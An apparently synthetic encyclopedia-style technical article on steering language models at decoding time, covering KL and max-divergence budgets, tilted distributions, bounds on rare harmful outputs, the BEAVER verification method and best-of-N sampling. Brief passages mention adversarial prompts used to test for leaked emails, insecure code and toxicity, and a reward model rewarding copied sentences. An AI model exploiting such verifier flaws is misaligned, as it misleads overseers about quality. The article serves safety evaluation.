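# Divergence-constrained decoding and verifier-guided sampling in language models

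## Base models, divergences and verifiers

Divergence-constrained decoding and verifier-guided sampling are two families of methods for steering a language model while it generates text, without changing its weights. Divergence-constrained decoding limits how far the distribution of outputs may move from that of a reference model. Verifier-guided sampling uses a verifier, a separate program or model that scores whole or partial answers, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use these methods, for example, to make generated code pass its tests or to keep a chatbot's replies inoffensive.

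### Generating text and steering it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities. The decoding program draws the next token from these and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a complete answer y, with tokens y1 to yH, is then a product:

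p0(y) = p0(y1) · p0(y2 | y1) · … · p0(yH | y1 … yH−1)

Every factor in the product also depends on the prompt. The product form makes it easy to compute the log-probability of a given answer and to draw independent answers, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Steering methods use both operations. The base model, p0, is the unmodified model from which steering starts. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Huang, Block and colleagues, it may already have been fine-tuned. The outputs of a steering method follow the steered distribution p, which differs from p0.

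Developers usually change what a model writes by training it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then train the language model to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this requires training several language models and sampling from one of them inside the training loop. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) adds that fine-tuning produces a static model that may have collapsed onto a narrow range of outputs. Developers also have to find the right training strength by trial, and each trial is a new training run. Liu and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by blending the logits of the base model and a single fine-tuned model during generation, with an adjustable weight. Their method doubles decoding time and memory.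 Steering at decoding time often reduces training but requires more computation on every query.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) needs only a model's output logits, so it works even when the user cannot access the model's weights. The user can later swap in a larger model that splits text into the same tokens. Yang and Klein also point out that fine-tuning for one attribute, such as formality, tends to bring in other features of the fine-tuning data.

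Decoding is one of several places to intervene without training. *PromptCD* (2026) lists prompts, whose effect is often inconsistent; edits to the network's internal activations, which need tuning for each behaviour; and changes to the token probabilities. According to *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), intervening on as few as 20% of tokens was enough for strong base models such as Qwen3 to match or beat heavily post-trained versions. That result probably depends partly on the strength of the base models, because a method that samples from a base model can only choose among what that model can produce. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this limit as fundamental.

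### Measuring the distance from the base model

Three quantities measure how far p has moved from p0, and all three are summaries of the ratio p(y)/p0(y).

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of the log ratio over outputs of p:

KL(p ‖ p0) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p0(y) )

With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Suppose steering removes an answer that the base model gives half the time, and scales up the rest. Then KL(p ‖ p0) is log 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas KL(p0 ‖ p) is infinite. Steering uses KL(p ‖ p0), which penalizes removing answers fairly lightly but is infinite if p gives any probability to an answer that p0 cannot produce. This direction is also convenient to estimate, since the average is over the steered model's own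 outputs.

The max divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio p(y)/p0(y) over all answers. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) places it in a family of divergences that Alfréd Rényi introduced, indexed by order. KL has order 1 and the max divergence has order infinity. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) interprets the max divergence as the worst-case counterpart of KL. An algorithm is differentially private if the max divergence between its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one record stays below a constant.

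The coverage coefficient is the average of the ratio p(y)/p0(y) over outputs of p, which is Σ p(y)²/p0(y). It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, Σ (p(y) − p0(y))²/p0(y), as expanding the square shows. A low value means that the base model already gives reasonable probability to the answers p favours, hence the name. Huang and colleagues use the term in this sense, but Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use it for the largest ratio, so results from the two papers are not directly comparable.

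The logarithm of the coverage coefficient is the Rényi divergence of order 2, and van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence never decreases as the order goes up. Hence

KL ≤ log(coverage coefficient) ≤ max divergence.

A cap on the max divergence therefore also caps the other two, but a cap on KL does not cap the max divergence. A method's divergence budget is the largest divergence it allows, and a budget in nats is hard to interpret without knowing which divergence it limits. Some methods use a trusted model as the reference instead of the base model, keeping a capable model close to one that developers assume is free of the fault in question.

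### Verifiers

An outcome verifier scores a complete answer, while a process verifier scores a partial one, so a decoding method can abandon or discourage a bad answer before it is finished. The ideal process verifier for sampling is a value function, which takes the beginning of an answer and returns the expected weight of the finished answer if the base model completes it.

Verifiers also differ in where the score comes from. Unit tests, proof checkers and grammars give exact scores because they apply fixed rules. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, calls these scores verifiable rewards. Other verifiers are models trained on examples, and these make mistakes.

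One of Yang and Klein's experiments uses both kinds of verifier. Their system had to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, and a rule-based program acted as an exact outcome verifier, checking each finished line for metre, rhyme and a sentence ending. To guide the writing, they also had to judge unfinished lines, so they trained small classifiers as learned process verifiers, which predicted from the beginning of a line whether the finished line would pass. Some rules need no such training, because a violation shows up at the first wrong word and the decoder can refuse that word. This is usually true of a data format's grammar, but not of topic or formality.

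An exact verifier is exact only about the rule it checks. Yang and Klein's checker passed 45% of Shakespeare's own completions, which they attributed to the narrowness of the rule. This makes it useful to distinguish the proxy score, which the verifier reports, from the true score, the quality it is meant to measure. The two can differ for more reasons when the verifier is learned. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward model to people's choices of the best among four texts. The researchers agreed with one another on such choices about 60% of the time. They agreed with the labellers they had hired 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts, where guessing would give 25%. The labellers preferred the trained language model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of cases. The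 model mostly copied whole sentences, and the researchers suspected that the labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

### The tilted distribution

A score r and a divergence have to be traded against each other somehow. The standard objective subtracts one from the other:

J(p) = (average of r over outputs of p) − β · KL(p ‖ p0)

The positive number β is a price, in units of score per nat. Rafailov and colleagues give a full derivation of the distribution that maximises J, and it takes only a few lines. First put both terms under one sum:

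J(p) = −β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / [ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The bracket is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z = Σ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) be its sum, and define the tilted distribution

p\*(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Replacing the bracket by Z · p\*(y) gives

J(p) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*).

The first term does not depend on p. The second term is zero when p equals p\* and negative otherwise. So p\* is the unique optimum, and any other distribution p has a lower J by exactly β · KL(p ‖ p\*). Maximising J is therefore the same task as sampling accurately from p\*.

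Adding a constant to every score leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because the constant cancels against Z. A reward model fitted to comparisons between answers to the same prompt determines only differences in score, so the constant it leaves undetermined has no effect. As β grows, the tilted distribution approaches the base model. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer or answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this collapse happens even if the score is perfect. Conversely, any distribution p that is positive exactly where p0 is positive is the tilted distribution for the score β · log(p/p0).

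Four possible answers are enough to see the numbers. Let β be 1.

| Answer | Score | p0 | p0 · exp(score) | Tilted p | p/p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.171 | 0.34 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.815 | 0.279 | 0.93 |
| C | 2 | 0.19 | 1.404 | 0.481 | 2.53 |
| D | 3 | 0.01 | 0.201 | 0.069 | 6.88 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 2.92, and dividing its entries by Z gives the fifth. The average score rises from 0.71 to about 1.45 at a KL of about 0.38 nats, so J is about 1.07. The unchanged base model has a J of 0.71. Always answering D would give a J of 3 − log 100, or about −1.61, which is why the best answer still appears only 7% of the time. The largest ratio is about 6.9 (a max divergence of 1.93 nats), and the coverage coefficient is about 2.0. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the probability of D to 0.24, the KL to 1.25 nats, the largest ratio to about 24 and the coverage coefficient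 to about 7.5.

A pass/fail verifier replaces the exponential weight with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If only C and D pass, the target is the base model's distribution conditional on passing, which gives C a probability of 0.95 and D a probability of 0.05. Both target-to-base ratios are then 1/0.2 = 5, where 0.2 is the base model's pass rate. KL, the max divergence and the log of the coverage coefficient all equal log 5, about 1.61 nats.

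Divergence-constrained methods start from a limit on the KL divergence. The distribution with the highest average score within that limit is a tilted one, with β just low enough for the KL to reach the limit. (A distribution with no more KL and a higher average score would have a higher J than p\*, which is impossible.) In the example, a limit of 0.38 nats gives β = 1 and a limit of 1.25 nats gives β = 0.5. Verifier-guided methods usually start from the score and β, or from a pass/fail rule, and do not set the divergence in advance. Other divergences give optima of other shapes; *Reinforcement Learning* cites work in favour of a chi-squared penalty.

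Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. Ziegler and colleagues generated continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10^112 different continuations. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the base model and reweighting them by exp(r/β), but at larger divergences they could not draw enough samples.

### Origins

The KL penalty came into language modelling through fine-tuning. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, who credited it to work by Natasha Jaques and co-authors from 2017 and 2019, used it to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on human comparisons. They wanted partly to keep the model within the range where its reward model was valid and partly to keep the text coherent, since the labellers judged only style. In some runs they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for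 descriptiveness. Two years later Yang and Klein steered a frozen model by Bayes' rule, multiplying each next-token probability by a classifier's estimate that the finished text would have the wanted attribute. Their method succeeded on 44% of the couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model, with some loss of fluency. Korbak and colleagues then connected the two approaches by treating p0 as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Fine-tuning approximates this posterior by adjusting weights, and decoding-time methods approximate it by sampling, so a bad result can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one. They acknowledged that the theory did not yet explain some regularities of RLHF, such as the roughly linear growth of reward with the square root of KL. *Conditioning Predictive Models*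 (2023) adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a KL threshold, and that the formal Bayesian result probably does not cover early stopping.

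## What a divergence budget guarantees about rare outcomes

Developers often put a divergence budget on a steered model because they fear some rare kind of output, such as a leaked password or a copied poem. Let A be the set of such outputs, q the probability that the base model produces one of them, and p(A) the probability that the steered model does. The largest p(A) possible within a budget of K nats depends heavily on which divergence the budget limits. If q is one in a million and K is 5, p(A) is at most 0.00015 under a max-divergence budget but can reach 0.41 under a KL-divergence budget.

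### Three bounds

If the max divergence is at most K, then p(y) ≤ e^K · p0(y) for every answer y. Summing over the answers in A gives

p(A) ≤ e^K · q.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this bound to limit the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted text, with a factor of 2^K because it measures K in bits. No tighter bound holds in general, because a steered model can multiply the probability of every answer in A by e^K and scale down the rest, as long as the total probability of A stays below one. Best-of-N satisfies the bound with K = log N, so it makes no outcome more than N times as likely.

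For the coverage coefficient C, write p(y) as the product of p(y)/√p0(y) and √p0(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products by the square roots of the two sums of squares:

p(A) ≤ √( Σ p(y)²/p0(y) ) · √( Σ p0(y) ) ≤ √(C · q)

Both sums run over A only. The first therefore cannot exceed C, and the second equals q.

The KL bound takes one more idea, the data-processing inequality. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state it for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared: transforming the data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. Here the transformation discards everything about an answer except whether it belongs to A. Each model then reduces to a biased coin. The steered model's coin lands on A with probability a = p(A), the base model's with probability q, and the divergence between the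 coins is at most K:

a · log(a/q) + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a)/(1 − q) ) ≤ K

Expanding the logarithms splits the left side into three parts. One is a · log(1/q). Another is (1 − a) · log(1/(1 − q)), which is never negative. The remainder, a · log a + (1 − a) · log(1 − a), is never below −log 2, the value it takes for a fair coin. So a · log(1/q) − log 2 ≤ K, which rearranges to

p(A) ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/q).

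For q = one in a million, the three bounds on p(A) are:

| Budget K (nats) | KL at most K | log C at most K | Max divergence at most K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.0027 | 0.0000074 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.012 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.022 |

Once the budget reaches log(1/q), here 13.8 nats, limiting any of the three divergences no longer limits the probability of A. Conditioning the base model on A produces A every time, and the resulting distribution has a divergence of exactly log(1/q) on all three measures. In the earlier example, conditioning on a verifier's pass similarly gave a divergence of log 5 on all three.

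Below that point, the bounds differ most in how they depend on rarity. If A were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, and K were still 5, the max-divergence bound would fall by a factor of a thousand and the coverage bound by a factor of about 32. The KL bound would fall only from 0.41 to 0.27, because it depends on the logarithm of q.

A max-divergence budget of log 100, or 4.6 nats, is enough to keep p(A) at or below one in ten thousand, a hundredfold increase over the base model. The bound √(C · q) is too loose to guarantee this at any budget, since C is at least 1 and the bound never drops below √q, or 0.001. Applying the coin argument to the chi-squared divergence gives a tighter bound, p(A) ≤ q + √((C − 1) · q · (1 − q)), which requires log C to stay below about 0.01. A KL budget would have to be no more than about 0.00036 nats. The mild tilt with β = 1 in the four-answer example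 used 0.38 nats, roughly a thousand times as much, so a KL budget this small probably allows almost no steering.

### Why an average leaves room for rare outcomes

The KL bound is nearly tight, so a better proof would not bring it much closer to the others. The only loose steps in the derivation are the log 2 and the small term dropped beside it. Solving the coin inequality numerically gives 0.18, 0.41 and 0.76 for the three budgets, compared with 0.19, 0.41 and 0.77 in the table. A steered model can attain these numerical solutions by scaling the probability of every outcome in A up by one factor and that of every other outcome down by another.

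Consider a steered model that produces A in one response out of ten, when the base model does so once in a million. It multiplies the probability of each answer in A by 100,000 and the probability of every other answer by about 0.9. Its KL divergence is

0.1 · log(100,000) + 0.9 · log(0.9) ≈ 1.15 − 0.09 = 1.06 nats.

A KL budget of 1.06 nats allows this model, even though best-of-N with a budget of log N = 1.06 could draw fewer than three answers. This is because KL averages the log ratio over outputs. The answers in A have a log ratio of 11.5, but they make up only a tenth of the outputs, and the rest have a log ratio slightly below zero. Max divergence is the largest log ratio, however rarely it occurs, so for this model it is 11.5 nats. The coverage coefficient C averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. A tenth of 100,000 is 10,000, so log C is about 9.2 nats.

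*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for the KL divergence needed to make a rare answer more common. Suppose a steered model copies the base model except that it gives one particular answer a small fraction α of the time. If α is still far above the base probability q, the KL divergence is roughly α · log(α/q). Making the answer appear once in a hundred responses instead of once in ten therefore requires very little divergence, about 0.08 nats by exact calculation. Extreme rarity does not raise the requirement much either. In one of the paper's examples, the answer has a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama 7B chat model, so no one would ever see it by sampling. Giving that answer 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while the max divergence would be about 1,335 nats.

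Whether a steering method produces such a distribution depends on its score. The one-in-ten model is the tilted distribution for a verifier that gives everything in A a score 11.6 · β higher than everything else, which is 1.16 points higher at β = 0.1. A flawed verifier could plausibly make an error of that size if its scores spread over several points, but not if they always lie between 0 and 1. In that case the largest possible weight in the tilted distribution is exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so the max divergence is at most 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1, and p(A) is at most 0.022. A developer who knows β and the range of the score can therefore get a max-divergence guarantee from a method designed around KL, provided that the method really samples from the tilted distribution.

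Vyas and colleagues offer another way to strengthen a KL budget. Suppose the log ratio stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of its average, except with probability δ over outputs of the steered model. Then, in nats,

p(A) ≤ e^((1 + ε)K) · q + δ.

This is nearly the max-divergence bound, with δ added for outputs whose log ratio is far from its average. The condition fails badly in the one-in-ten example, where the log ratio takes only two values, 11.5 and −0.1, and neither is near the average of 1.06. Even a generous ε leaves δ at 0.1, the probability that the developer wanted to rule out. If a decoder computes its own next-token probabilities, the developer can record the log ratio of each sampled answer and look for outliers. A few thousand samples without an outlier would support a δ of about 0.001, which is some reassurance but still a thousand times larger than q.

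### Budgets over tokens and over responses

Many decoding methods set a limit for each token, so a developer has to know what the limits add up to over a whole answer. Since both models build an answer's probability as a product over tokens, the log ratio is a sum:

log( p(y)/p0(y) ) = Σ log( p(yt | y1 … yt−1) / p0(yt | y1 … yt−1) )

Now average both sides over outputs of the steered model. Given the text before position t, the average of the term for that position is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. This gives the chain rule:

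KL(p ‖ p0) = Σ ( average over beginnings y1 … yt−1 of the KL at token t )

The average is over prefixes that the steered model writes, which the base model might rarely produce. If a decoder keeps the KL divergence at or below k for every token, whatever came before, the total for an answer of H tokens is at most H · k. A limit of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens gives 5 nats, the middle row of the table. A decoder that steers only one token in five could allow 0.05 nats on each of those tokens for the same total. Per-token limits on the max divergence and on log C add up in the same way, though the sum is then only an upper limit on the value for the whole answer.

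Under a per-token limit, the total divergence allowed grows with the length of the answer. At 0.1 nats per token, the total passes 13.8 nats after 138 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Beyond that length, the per-token limit alone does not rule out a steered model that always produces a one-in-a-million outcome, whichever divergence measure the developer chose.

The risk also grows with the number of responses. If a model gives n independent responses, the chance that at least one falls in A is 1 − (1 − p(A))^n, which is at most n · p(A). The max-divergence budget of 5 nats allows a p(A) of 0.00015, so the chance of at least one response in A can reach 14% over a thousand responses and 77% over ten thousand. With the KL budget of 1.06 nats, it can reach 65% over ten responses. For the unsteered base model, the chance is 0.1% over a thousand responses, 1% over ten thousand and 63% over a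 million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) observes that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties".

A developer can instead set one budget for a whole session, treating the session as a single long output. The event to bound is then at least one bad response in the session, which has a base probability of about 0.001 for a thousand responses. With a shared budget of 5 nats, the steered model's probability of this event is at most 0.15 if the budget caps the max divergence and at most 0.82 if it caps KL. The max-divergence limit is hardly better than if every response had its own 5 nats, because one bad response is enough to cause the event and the steered model can use the whole budget on that response.

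These calculations assume the same q every time. In practice q depends on the prompt, and a user who finds a prompt that works will probably send it again.

### How small is q?

All three bounds assume q is known, but q is hard to measure for rare outcomes. The obvious method is to sample from the base model and count how many outputs fall in A. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes what this can establish with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If none of n samples falls in A, the upper end of the interval is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. To be 95% confident that q is at most one in a million for a single prompt, a developer needs about 3.7 million samples with none in A, and a checker has to judge every sample.

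With small samples the interval is very wide. Nazeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 generated tokens per test, and most of the upper limits were between 0.04 and 0.28. They also developed a method that searches directly for harmful answers, favouring continuations whose internal activations resemble those of known harmful answers. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds is a guaranteed lower bound on q, however poor the search. For one request to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the lower bound was about 4 in 10 million, and the upper limit from sampling was about 5 in 100, more than 100,000 times higher. Only the upper limit is useful in a budget guarantee, because a lower bound can show only that q is too large.

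Suppose a developer draws 10,000 answers from the base model and finds none in A. The upper limit on q is then about 0.00037. With a max-divergence budget of 5 nats, p(A) is at most 0.055, and with a KL budget of 5 nats it is at most 0.72. If the developer instead drew 10,000 answers from the steered model and found none in A, the upper limit on p(A) would be about 0.00037 without any divergence bound.

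A budget is therefore most useful when there is evidence besides sampling that q is small, or when one expensive measurement of the base model has to serve for many steered versions of it. Vyas and colleagues have such evidence because their reference model never saw the copyrighted text during training, and they expect its chance of reproducing the text by accident to shrink exponentially with the text's length. Similarly, someone whose base model imitates a trusted person can argue that the person would hardly ever do A. Such arguments can fail for some prompts. Vyas and colleagues point out that a user can paste the copyrighted text into the prompt and ask for a copy, and even a model that never trained on it will probably comply.

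Multilevel splitting is a statistical method that estimates small probabilities with fewer samples than plain counting, by breaking a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. If an event requires passing six thresholds in turn, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, then the event's probability is one in a million, and a modest number of samples at each threshold is enough to estimate the fraction that pass. Parulekar and Liu adapt this method to the internal activations of transformers with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimate the chance that a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice, whereas a budget guarantee concerns the answers that a model samples for a given prompt. Their results are also estimates, not bounds, and because the method samples from a fitted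 approximation to the real distribution of activations, errors in the fit carry over into the estimates. They find that a competing method that tends to overestimate does better when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

### Certain bounds from BEAVER

A language model gives the exact probability of every answer it might write, so one can in principle bound q without statistical error. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by building a tree of possible answers, starting from the empty one. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved entry. If the entry is an unfinished answer, one run of the network gives the probability of every possible next token, and each extension becomes a new entry. If the answer is finished, a checker decides whether it is acceptable. The total probability of the answers found unacceptable so far is a lower bound on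 q, and adding the probability of all unresolved entries gives an upper bound. Both bounds are certain to hold whenever the user stops, because the finished and unresolved entries always have a total probability of 1.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. The checker rejects any command that contains *rm*, *chmod* or the path of the password file. After the network's first run, the probability that the command begins with *ls* is 0.60, compared with 0.12 for *rm* and 0.05 for *chmod*. After eight runs, BEAVER has confirmed acceptable commands with a total probability of 0.58 and one deletion command with a probability of 0.09. The chance of an unacceptable command therefore lies between 0.09 and 0.42. With some checkers, including this one, a command that starts unacceptably stays unacceptable whatever follows, so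 BEAVER can reject *rm* and *chmod* as soon as they appear. This raises the lower bound to 0.17 and saves three runs.

Suppose the user wants to resolve every beginning with a probability above some tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that extends one beginning per run of the network can do this in fewer runs than one that takes the most probable entry first.

BEAVER was tested on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks concerned leaked email addresses, insecure C and C++ code, and toxic text, with 300 prompts for each. Every prompt combined a request with adversarial instructions, and a prompt counted as risky if the model's chance of an unacceptable answer was above 10%. The baseline sampled whole answers and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the baseline did, with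 less than a quarter of the network runs. On code, it proved 1.2 times as many. On the email task, where answers were very short, both methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the baseline took about 13 times as many runs.

BEAVER is much better at proving that q is large than that it is tiny. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. The average gap between the bounds shrank from 0.39 to 0.15 for code and from 0.27 to 0.18 for toxicity, and each tenfold cut in tolerance took five to seven times as many runs. The upper bound on q can't be smaller than the gap, so it still averaged at least 0.15. If the gap for code kept shrinking at the same rate, reaching one in a million would take about 25 more tenfold cuts. The gap closes slowly because a model can phrase the same harmless reply in an enormous number of ways, each improbable.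 BEAVER also drops the least probable tokens to save memory and counts them as unresolved. In the main experiments, this alone left about 2% of the probability unresolved for code and toxicity.

The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation required rises steeply with length. BEAVER also needs a deterministic checker, and its guarantee doesn't cover outputs that the checker misjudges. Lowering the temperature and sampling from only the top 20 tokens at each step narrowed the gap considerably, to 0.01 for code and 0.04 for toxicity. A developer could presumably run the same search on a steered model and bound p(A) directly if the steering method produces explicit next-token probabilities, which best-of-N does not.

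The email results also call into question the assumption that q is small. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of their adversarial prompts give the model more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from the leaked set. When q is 0.1, a budget of 2.3 nats on any of the three divergences lets the steered model produce A every time.

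## Choosing among complete answers

Best-of-N limits the max divergence without computing any probabilities. The decoding program draws N independent answers from the base model, a verifier scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. Suppose for now that a higher score always means a better answer.

### How best-of-N changes the distribution

In the earlier four-answer example, the base model gives A half the time, B 30%, C 19% and D 1%, and the scores rise from 0 for A to 3 for D. With N = 4, the program returns A only if all four draws are A, which has a probability of 0.5^4, or about 0.06. All four draws are A or B with a probability of 0.8^4, or 0.41, so B is the best of them with a probability of 0.41 − 0.06 = 0.35. The same subtraction gives 0.55 for C and 0.04 for D. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n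 Alignment Policy*, give the general rule for answers that all have different scores:

p(y) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N

Here F(y) is the probability that a base-model answer scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

Best-of-4 raises the average score from 0.71 to 1.57 at a KL of 0.56 nats. A tilted distribution attains 1.61, the highest average possible at that KL, so best-of-4 loses very little. Beirami and colleagues found similarly small losses in their examples.

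A real model has far too many answers to list, so it is easier to work with ranks. Let the rank u of an answer be the share of base-model answers that score below it. If no single answer is at all likely, the ranks of base-model answers lie evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N ranks is below u with probability u^N, which means that best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N · u^(N−1). For N = 16 this factor is 16 at the very top, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and about 0.0005 at the median. The KL divergence is the average log of the factor, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. Over the outputs of best-of-N, log u averages −1/N. Hence

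KL(p ‖ p0) = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers used it as if it were always exact. An answer with a sizeable probability covers a range of ranks, and by the data-processing inequality, discarding the exact rank cannot raise the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, by Mroueh and Nitsure, also discusses the bound. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), Mroueh's proof does not need every score to be different.

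When scores do not tie, the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. Long answers are usually improbable enough for the formula to be nearly exact, but short factual ones may not be. Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula well above the true value at N of about 20. Ties also make the formula overestimate the KL. With a pass/fail verifier and a base model that passes a fifth of the time, best-of-16 has a KL of 1.44 nats instead of 1.84, and the KL cannot exceed log 5 for any N. Published comparisons that relied on the formula have therefore made best-of-N look somewhat worse than it is.

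Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate of the KL divergence that uses only N and the base model's probability of the returned answer. They have not proved that the estimate is on average at least as large as the true value, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials suggest that it is.

### The limit of N on any answer

Best-of-N can return y only if at least one of the N draws is y. Each draw is y with probability p0(y), so the chance that any of them is y is at most N times as large:

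p(y) ≤ N · p0(y)

The max divergence is therefore at most log N, and the same argument applies to any set of answers. The proof does not use the score, so the limit holds even if the verifier is wrong.

At N = 1,000, an outcome that the base model produces once in a million responses has a probability of at most 0.001 after selection. The KL divergence of 5.91 nats alone would allow a probability of 0.48. The coverage coefficient, which is at most N²/(2N − 1), or about 500 here, gives an intermediate bound of 0.022.

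### What N answers cost

Beirami and colleagues measure the benefit of best-of-N by its win rate, the chance that the returned answer outscores a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. If N + 1 answers are drawn from the base model and one is set aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to score highest when there are no ties. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(N + 1), and best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1). Ties can only reduce this win rate, so N/(N + 1) is an upper bound. The table compares this bound with the compute needed for a 500-token answer.

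| N | KL bound (nats) | Max-divergence bound (nats) | Highest win rate | Tokens generated | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 80.0% | 2,000 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 94.1% | 8,000 | 16 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 4.85 | 99.2% | 64,000 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 99.9% | 500,000 | 1,000 |

Going from 16 answers to 1,000 takes about 60 times as much computation and raises the win rate by less than six percentage points. But the win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is, and for a hard mathematics problem the thousandth answer could be the first correct one.

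KL divergence also limits how much the average score can improve. Mroueh and Nitsure show that the gain is at most a multiple of √KL if extreme scores are about as rare under the base model as in a normal distribution. For scores between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues show that the gain is at most R · √(KL/2). In the four-answer example, this bound is 1.59 for best-of-4, and the actual gain is 0.86. Reward in RLHF grows roughly linearly with √KL, which is about as fast as these conditions permit.

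A neural network verifier must also process each 500-token answer. It can process all 500 tokens at once, which takes much less time than generating them, but a verifier as large as the base model roughly doubles the total arithmetic.

The N answers are independent, so a developer with enough hardware can generate them in parallel in little more time than one answer takes. Memory is usually the constraint. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, could fit 120 answers at a time on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. They report that practical values of N range from 4 to 128, and note that matching the best fine-tuning methods may take between 1,000 and 60,000 answers.

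### Thresholds and quantilizers

The program can also keep drawing until an answer reaches a set score, rather than fixing N, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a base-model answer reaches that score with probability w, this takes 1/w draws on average. The output follows the base model's distribution conditional on passing, as with a pass/fail verifier, so the KL is log(1/w). If no scores tie, the win rate is 1 − w/2.

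With w = 1/16, rewind-and-repeat uses 16 draws on average, like best-of-16. It has a higher win rate (96.9% compared with 94.1%) but also a higher KL (2.77 nats compared with 1.84). Raising w to 0.16 lowers the KL to that of best-of-16 and the average number of draws to 6.3, but reduces the win rate to 92.0%. Best-of-N is therefore better for developers who want to stay close to the base model, and rewind-and-repeat is better for those who are mainly short of computing power. The number of draws can also be used to estimate the KL. If the program stops at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL on average. For example, stopping at the fifth draw gives an estimate of 2.08 nats.

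A serious drawback of a fixed threshold is that the developer doesn't choose the number of draws or the divergence. On a prompt where only one base-model answer in 10,000 reaches the threshold, the program needs 10,000 draws on average and the divergence rises to 9.2 nats.

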